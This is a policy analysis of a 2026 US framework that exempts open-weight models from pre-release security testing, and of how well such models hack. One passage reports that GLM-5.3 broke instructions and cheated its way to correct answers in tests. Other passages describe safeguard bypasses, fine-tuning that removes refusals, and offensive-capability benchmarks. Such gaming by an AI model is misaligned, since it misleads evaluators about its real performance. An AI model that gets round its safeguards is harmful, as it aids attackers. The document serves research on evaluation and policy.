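In July 2024, under the previous administration, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration also saw no need to restrict open-weight models immediately, but it advised the government to monitor them for emerging dangers (Fortune, 2024). This advice supports the exemption only in part, because a voluntary review restricts nothing and would be one way to do the monitoring.

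The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 forced officials to be more specific. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He called covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable but defended legitimate distillation as vital to the "open innovation ecosystem". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. The exemption fits that approach because it keeps open-weight models out of the testing framework and leaves alleged theft to be handled by other means.

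Officials disagreed about nearly everything else. One senior White House official told WIRED that the dispute over Chinese AI was "an argument with ten sides". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese labs with sanctions, and Cairncross also took a fairly hard line. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March and still had direct access to him, wanted the government to stay out. They were much closer on American open models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had considered incentives for the top US labs to make open-weight models. Bessent had told Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that America and its allies had to develop their own open models faster or lose the AI race to China.

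### The lobbying in July

For much of July, companies were fighting over a possible ban on Chinese open models rather than testing. Parts of the administration had wanted a ban for some time. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). That year, officials also considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these efforts. Some of those colleagues, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left the White House.

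Kimi K3 revived the idea. *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, in The Decoder, cites a New York Times report that Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene. They discussed sanctions, the blacklist, new Commerce rules, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they backed off, at least for now, and turned to making American models more competitive.

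That outcry included an open letter of July 24, which Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. They compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet as well as military and scientific systems. They argued that open weights let a university or a small company build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and use expensive frontier models only for the few tasks that need them. They also argued that open weights lower prices by making developers, cloud companies and chip makers compete, and let customers keep their data and change suppliers without losing what they have built.

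The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2 in this way. The signatories also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

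The letter's signatories opposed "premature restrictions on open models", but they did not ask for an exemption from testing. They wanted public investment in evaluation tools and praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A voluntary 30-day review could count as either a premature restriction or a rigorous evaluation, and the letter does not make clear which. It is therefore good evidence of why officials dropped the idea of a ban, but much weaker evidence of why they narrowed the framework.

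Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, the day before the White House meeting, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, became the public face of the campaign. On July 24, he defended open models in his first post on X, and he spent part of the next week in Washington. He met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump there, Mitchell reported, and discussed open-source models with Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). The meetings took place only days before officials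 presented the framework, but none of these accounts includes a request from Huang for an exemption. The administration had already favored open models for a year, so perhaps the visit only reinforced that view.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement that Anthropic published a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. In his view, that danger doesn't depend on whether the model has open weights, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

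Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Open-weight models may be riskier here because their developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails, and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. To be effective, the testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

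Amodei and the signatories both reject a ban and accept that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, at least in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He thinks testing should settle such questions case by case, and that exempting a whole category of models in advance means assuming that wide access to them favours defenders.

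Open-weight developers had reasons to be wary of this proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, and notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than Anthropic would. For a company whose business is publishing weights, blocking a release effectively bans that model. The industry also doubted the closed developers' motives. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, so this does not directly contradict Amodei's denial. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which could mean something short of a ban.

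OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter, and a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The same spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The White House's choice of voluntary tests for closed models alone was a setback for Amodei, according to Bloomberg's report as summarized by 观察者网.

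### The motives that outsiders suggest

One practical explanation, though it seems weak, is that testing open models achieves little. Anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, which would make a government safety review "pretty toothless", in the words of Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. That would be a good reason not to test the safeguards, but the June order is about measuring hacking skill, which a model keeps when someone removes its refusals. CAISI also already tests closed models with their safeguards reduced. And officials told companies that they might add open models later, which they would hardly consider if they thought such tests were useless.

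Others attribute the exemption to capability. If the best open models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones, the government can concentrate on the closed ones. Officials had recent evidence of such a gap. On July 23, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation that put Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Lutnick played the model down the same day, and Sacks wrote that the "Kimi Panic" needed to stop. The reports that open models might face review after a breakthrough also suggest that capability mattered to officials.

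However, a gap in capability does not explain why the definition needs a separate condition about openness. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so a weaker open model would be excluded anyway. The condition matters only for an open model capable enough to meet the other conditions, and the capability argument does not apply to such a model. The gap may explain why officials thought the exemption carried little risk, but they must have had another reason to write it in. Open models' lag in hacking would also be less reassuring if the reviews cover other dangers. The Times reported that officials told companies they would check whether models could help make biological weapons, a wider remit than the Journal and Politico described.

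Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a political motive, telling Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so officials who want open models as a check on the closed developers have to tolerate Chinese ones. Sacks has this fear. In July he called the leading closed labs a duopoly by revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also has influence. In May he helped persuade Trump to drop a draft order with a 90-day review, and he weakened parts of the June order at the last minute. But no report connects him to the August definition. The framework is also an odd way to restrain a duopoly, since it gives the largest closed developers a regular working relationship with the government, and customers may come to see their models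 as officially approved.

The best-supported explanation is that officials wanted more American open models, a goal they have stated on the record since 2025. Tech Brew thought this was more likely to be the main reason, and the Journal similarly described the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. This goal also explains why officials would want to exempt all open-weight models, so that developers don't have to guess at a secret threshold.

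The exemption is poorly targeted for this purpose, though, because it also covers Chinese open models and so does not favor American ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could give Chinese developers a boost, "which is probably not what they want". And if the review is as light as officials describe, an exemption from it encourages developers much less than computing power or money would.

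Another White House document complicates this explanation. In August, Kratsios's office published a strategy for national security technology that lists 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* that the 24-page strategy does not mention open weights. The omission may not mean much, because the lists are explicitly not comprehensive and the office still owed a separate plan for AI. But if promoting American open models was the reason for the exemption, officials did not treat it as a priority in a strategy they published the same month.

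## How good are the exempted models at hacking?

In mid-2026, the best open-weight models could hack about as well as the closed models of four to seven months earlier, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. The gap was roughly the same when officials described the exemption to companies on August 4. Ten days later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on writing working attacks.

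### How evaluators test hacking skill

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness that the model must exploit to read it. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. CAISI built its CTF-Archive benchmark from 285 difficult exercises on a training platform at Arizona State University, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI has its own set of short tasks, some of which a data analyst could do and others that typically require ten years or more of security experience. Good results show that a model knows the techniques, but they are weaker evidence about real attacks, because every exercise has a solution and the model doesn't have to choose a target or link many steps together.

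Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long attack. A range is a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses, and the evaluator measures how far along the chain the model gets. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that finishes the range can therefore probably attack small, weakly defended businesses once it is inside their networks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) interpreted such a result this way. A bank with a security team would be much harder to attack.

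Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, which gives it a good idea of where the flaw is. It then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. The test has 16 milestones, from reaching and crashing the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Models get credit for each milestone they reach, so a model can score 30% without completing an attack.

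CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, which is an earlier stage. Finding a way to crash a program is only a start, because many crashes are useless to an attacker or have causes already reported. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a case in which people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine new flaws.

### The best results in 2026

Chinese open models improved slowly for some time after CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at hacking and mathematics.

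GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was a bigger step. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking so far, but still well behind the strongest closed models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers. It tested the closed models with the filters on their developers' servers switched off.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The agencies called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their overall rating of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone.

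Kimi K3 did better on the range than its average suggests. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier testing. One success may be enough for an attacker who can make ten attempts, but in a real network the nine failures might alert the defenders.

The security company Irregular evaluated Kimi K3 on its own servers and came to a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never finished a scenario. Kimi K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks that require new research on real targets.

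Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and considered the model risky enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). It remained behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

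Outside evaluators have confirmed much of the improvement that developers report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an October 30 assessment that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

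In separate tests, Irregular also caught the model breaking instructions, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described as cheating. This doesn't invalidate the three completed attacks, but it is a reason to check how a model reached an answer before counting that answer as evidence of hacking skill.

The table compares the main results. "Closed models" means the comparison models that each evaluator chose, so the rows do not share one standard.

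| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive, hardest subset | GLM-5.2: 39.3%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: about 32% | GPT-5.5: 70.5%; Mythos Preview: 65.6%; Opus 4.8: 48.4% | CAISI, July |
| ExploitBench | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% | CAISI, July |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 20 of 41 flaws fully exploited, against none for Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
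| The Last Ones | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps on average, finished in 1 of 10 attempts | Leading US models: 28.5 steps on average; the best finished in 7 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| CyberGym | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai, relayed by ChinaTechNews, August |
| ExploitBench | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher | Z.ai, relayed by ChinaTechNews and Axios, August |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is weaker than GLM-5.2 but much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same step.

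CAISI's rankings also set a rough upper limit on the hacking ability of open models that are tested less. If GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking in June, American open models available at the time, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, were probably weaker. CAISI said the same of GLM-5.3 on September 17, so it is presumably also better at hacking than Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which AskFuzz listed with Kimi K3 as the most powerful open-weight models of early August on general rankings. As far as hacking is concerned, the exemption therefore matters most for Chinese models.

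Moonshot has since tried to limit this skill by removing hacking-related material from the training data and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 24. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still allow them to catch up with the closed models.

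### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed models by finding the earlier closed model it matches on a test and counting the time between their releases.

UK AISI gave several models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched only the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it could have tested at the time, so open-weight models probably took four months to match Opus 4.6 on these tasks.

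The same model lagged further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, which put it level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, so the headline estimate of four to seven months applies only to the best open model.

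UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular favours the second explanation, because it thinks open models know enough about security but are less reliable over long operations.

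CAISI reached the same four months by a statistical route. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Software then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. This method can compare models that have taken somewhat different tests. It placed the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 close to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability, which includes science, mathematics and software engineering, was closer to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore nearer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

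GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, lagged by 5.7 months in a study that rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, according to a copy of the newsletter Import AI on 4o4-ai.

Open models lag closed ones by much less in tests of finding flaws. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 was roughly in the same range as Mythos at detecting targeted vulnerabilities about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, where the model is told about the flaw and has to build the attack, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Defenders who want to scan old code can therefore get nearly the best available help from an open model, but a closed model is more useful to attackers who need a working exploit.

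Measuring the lag in months can also mislead when closed models improve unevenly. In June GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models was larger than "four months" suggests. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would make similar jumps.

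GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4% against the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The two models were announced about four months apart. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, and small differences in how it is run can affect the score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one CAISI publication and 24% in another. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing of powerful open models, but their conclusion fits the other evidence.

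If it is right, then within weeks of the exemption an open-weight model reached roughly the level of hacking ability that had alarmed the White House in April. By then the best closed models had improved again. The leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the July evaluation, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

According to noze, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Since anyone can download GLM-5.2, another well-funded group could in principle have trained it further in the same way. Testing an open model at release may therefore underestimate how capable people can later make it.

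People can also combine open models. In ten penetration-testing scenarios on the site dualuse, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 found different weaknesses, and their combined results matched Claude Opus 4.7's. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, which accounts for some of the gain. An attacker has no reason to use only one model, but most evaluations test them one at a time.

### What attackers can use, and what they have done

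These comparisons overstate the advantage that closed models give an ordinary attacker, because evaluators tested those models with their filters off, and a criminal who signs up for one gets the filtered version. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. A less capable model may therefore be more useful to a criminal if its safeguards are easier to bypass.

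Other evaluators also found that open models seldom refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI had a similar result with GLM-5.2 across its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, the testers asked again.

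Evidence that attackers have used open-weight models is much weaker. The most concrete case is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found the attackers used "open-source AI agents". An agent is software that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, and Axios does not identify the model, so the case suggests but does not show that the attackers used an open-weight one.

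Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that people on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions show interest in using the model for hacking, but they aren't evidence that anyone used it in an attack. The best-documented break-ins of the summer involved closed models during their developers' own tests.

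The small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators see only the traces the attack leaves on the victim's machines, which may not reveal which model wrote the code or whether a model wrote it at all.

### The order to stop publishing

Much of the best public evidence comes from CAISI, which the administration told in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story named Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The halt was to last until officials had implemented the June order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Companies would still submit models, but the results would mostly stay inside the government.

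Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that this helps American companies that build models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The halt was either short or incomplete. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8. It must have published the full report after July 17, because the report gives Z.ai's market value as of that date. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 followed on July 23, and the assessment of GLM-5.3 in September.

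All three assessments concern Chinese open-weight models and include American closed models only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a reader can look up their release dates and calculate a lag. The Kimi K3 evaluation gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, so it shows that Kimi K3 was well behind but not by how many months.

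## What could testing before release achieve for a model that anyone can download?

Testing an open-weight model before release could show how well it hacks and give defenders time to repair some of the flaws it finds. It could do much less to prevent later misuse, because the developer loses control of the model once it publishes the weights. A month is long enough to measure the model's hacking ability. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, but attackers had been free to use it throughout that time. A test before release would produce much the same score, early enough for someone to act on it.

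### What a month makes possible

If a developer gives the government a model for the full 30 days that the June order allows, testers can first measure its hacking skill, which is as easy to do for an open model as for a closed one. They can also use the model to look for flaws in real software and warn the companies that maintain the software about any they find, so that those companies can write patches.

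Testing a model before release does not automatically lead to warnings or patches. Only the government has access for the first 30 days, and trusted partners get the model later. Section 2(d) of the White House order creates a clearinghouse to find and validate software flaws and coordinate patches, but the order does not require testers to report the flaws they find to it. If an open-weight developer published its model on day 31, most defenders would get it on the same day as attackers. To give defenders a head start, the testers would have to pass on flaws during the 30 days, or the developer would have to add its own period of early access for partners.

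Giving partners access to a model before its wider release can achieve a lot. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai included a much shorter partner stage for GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, after which Z.ai opened wider access through its own service and finally released the weights. The whole process took two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the rule at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and can keep that requirement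 for as long as they like.

Testers may also find that a model's safeguards are weak. The developer of a closed model can respond by training a new filter, as Anthropic did in June, and can do so again after launch. Before publication, an open-weight developer can train the model to refuse more requests, but people who download it can reverse that training.

The last difference is that a developer can withdraw a closed model after release, but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading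 that model more than 3 million times a month.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure hacking skill | Yes | Yes, but the result must allow for later fine-tuning |
| Warn defenders | Yes | Yes |
| Patch software before attackers have the model | Yes, and the developer can extend the time | Yes, until publication |
| Adjust safeguards | Yes, before and after launch | Only before publication, and users can remove them |
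| Delay or stage the release | Yes, and restrictions can be permanent | Yes, until publication |
| Withdraw the model later | Yes | No |

### Is the test worth doing?

One argument against testing open models is that the safeguards are removable. Tech Brew made it briefly when it called such a review toothless. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A safety review is useful only if it makes the released model safer.
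2. It does this by checking and improving the model's safeguards.
3. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.
4. A voluntary review cannot stop a developer from publishing, whatever the testers find.
5. Reviewing open models is therefore pointless.

The third premise is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or the motive. Lack of skill is not much of a barrier, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for others to use, as Tse and colleagues point out.

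The first two premises are the weak ones. A review can protect people without changing the model. If testers tell a browser maker about a flaw on day 10 and the company fixes it by day 25, the fix works against every version of the model, including those that never refuse a request. A model's hacking score doesn't depend on refusals either. The fact that users can remove safeguards is a good reason not to spend the month testing them, but it doesn't justify skipping the hacking tests or the warnings to software makers.

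The fourth premise is true of closed models too, so it cannot justify exempting only open ones. A developer may also act on bad results voluntarily. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 without any American official asking it to.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that publication is irreversible:

1. After publication, a developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw an open model.
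2. If it discovers a danger too late, it therefore cannot undo the release.
3. Any precaution that depends on the developer's control has to come before publication.
4. Testing is the best way to find out which precautions the model needs.
5. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the irreversibility of an open release makes "every pre-release action all the more important". Even Nathan Lambert, who argued against restricting open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, admitted that an open model as capable as Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares.

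Testing an open model before release is more useful than testing it afterward only if someone acts on the result. If the developer publishes on schedule and the testers warn nobody, an early test is no better than a late one. Early testing also matters less when the new model is no better than the open models people can already download, because an attacker gains little from it.

The two arguments are otherwise compatible. Both imply that testers of an open model should focus on finding out what it can do once its safeguards are removed, and on telling defenders what they find.

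### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. During a 30-day test, defenders learn about the flaws and patch 600, leaving 400. Suppose also that a closed model's filters prevent attackers from finding 90% of the flaws, and that nothing prevents attackers from using an open model.

| Model | Flaws that attackers can find if it launches untested | Flaws that attackers can find if it launches after the test |
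|---|---|---|
| Closed, with filters | 100 | 40 |
| Open-weight | 1,000 | 400 |

The same month of patching removes 60 flaws from attackers' reach if the model is closed and 600 if it is open, because the open model has no other protection. The difference depends entirely on how well the closed model's filters work. If attackers could easily get past them, the month of patching would remove 600 flaws in both cases.

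Suppose instead that the closed developer stages its release, launching only to trusted partners on day 31, while defenders keep patching 150 flaws a month. Two months later, 100 flaws remain. When the developer then opens the model to the public, the filters leave attackers with about 10 of them.

If the open-weight developer publishes on day 31, defenders may patch just as quickly, or perhaps faster because more of them have the model. But attackers can search for the same flaws during those two months. The developer could instead copy the closed release and keep the model with partners until only 100 flaws remain, but publication would then expose all 100.

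In practice, a patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, so many of the 600 repaired flaws would still be usable against hospitals or small companies that update slowly. Attackers can also use patches to work out where to look for flaws, as the models that take ExploitBench do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

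Defenders may also have had more than 30 days' notice. UK AISI found that the best open models trail closed ones by some months, so organisations with access to a stronger closed model could already have found many of the 1,000 flaws. If they had patched 800 before the open model was ready, the test could help with 200 at most. A month of early access is therefore most valuable for an open model at or near the frontier, the kind that officials were reportedly planning to add to the framework.

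It is also uncertain how quickly exposed flaws lead to attacks. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considered this a point against banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

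### Testing what a model could become

An ordinary evaluation tests the model the developer is about to publish. For an open model, testers also need to know what a skilled attacker could turn it into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case requires testing open models under malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. The researchers first produced a version that refused almost no harmful requests and was as capable as before. They then used OpenAI's own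 training methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They kept the resulting models private.

For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and gave it a web browser and standard security tools. Its scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. Without hints, no model succeeded on any of the five simulated networks. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be feasible when searching code offline but would probably attract attention on a live network.

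Removing the refusals made no difference to hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

The biology results improved much more, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use the browser. But it beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. That conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

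Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and they used simple tools. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models they compared gpt-oss with, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier. OpenAI was judging its own product, so results from an outside tester with the same access would have been more convincing.

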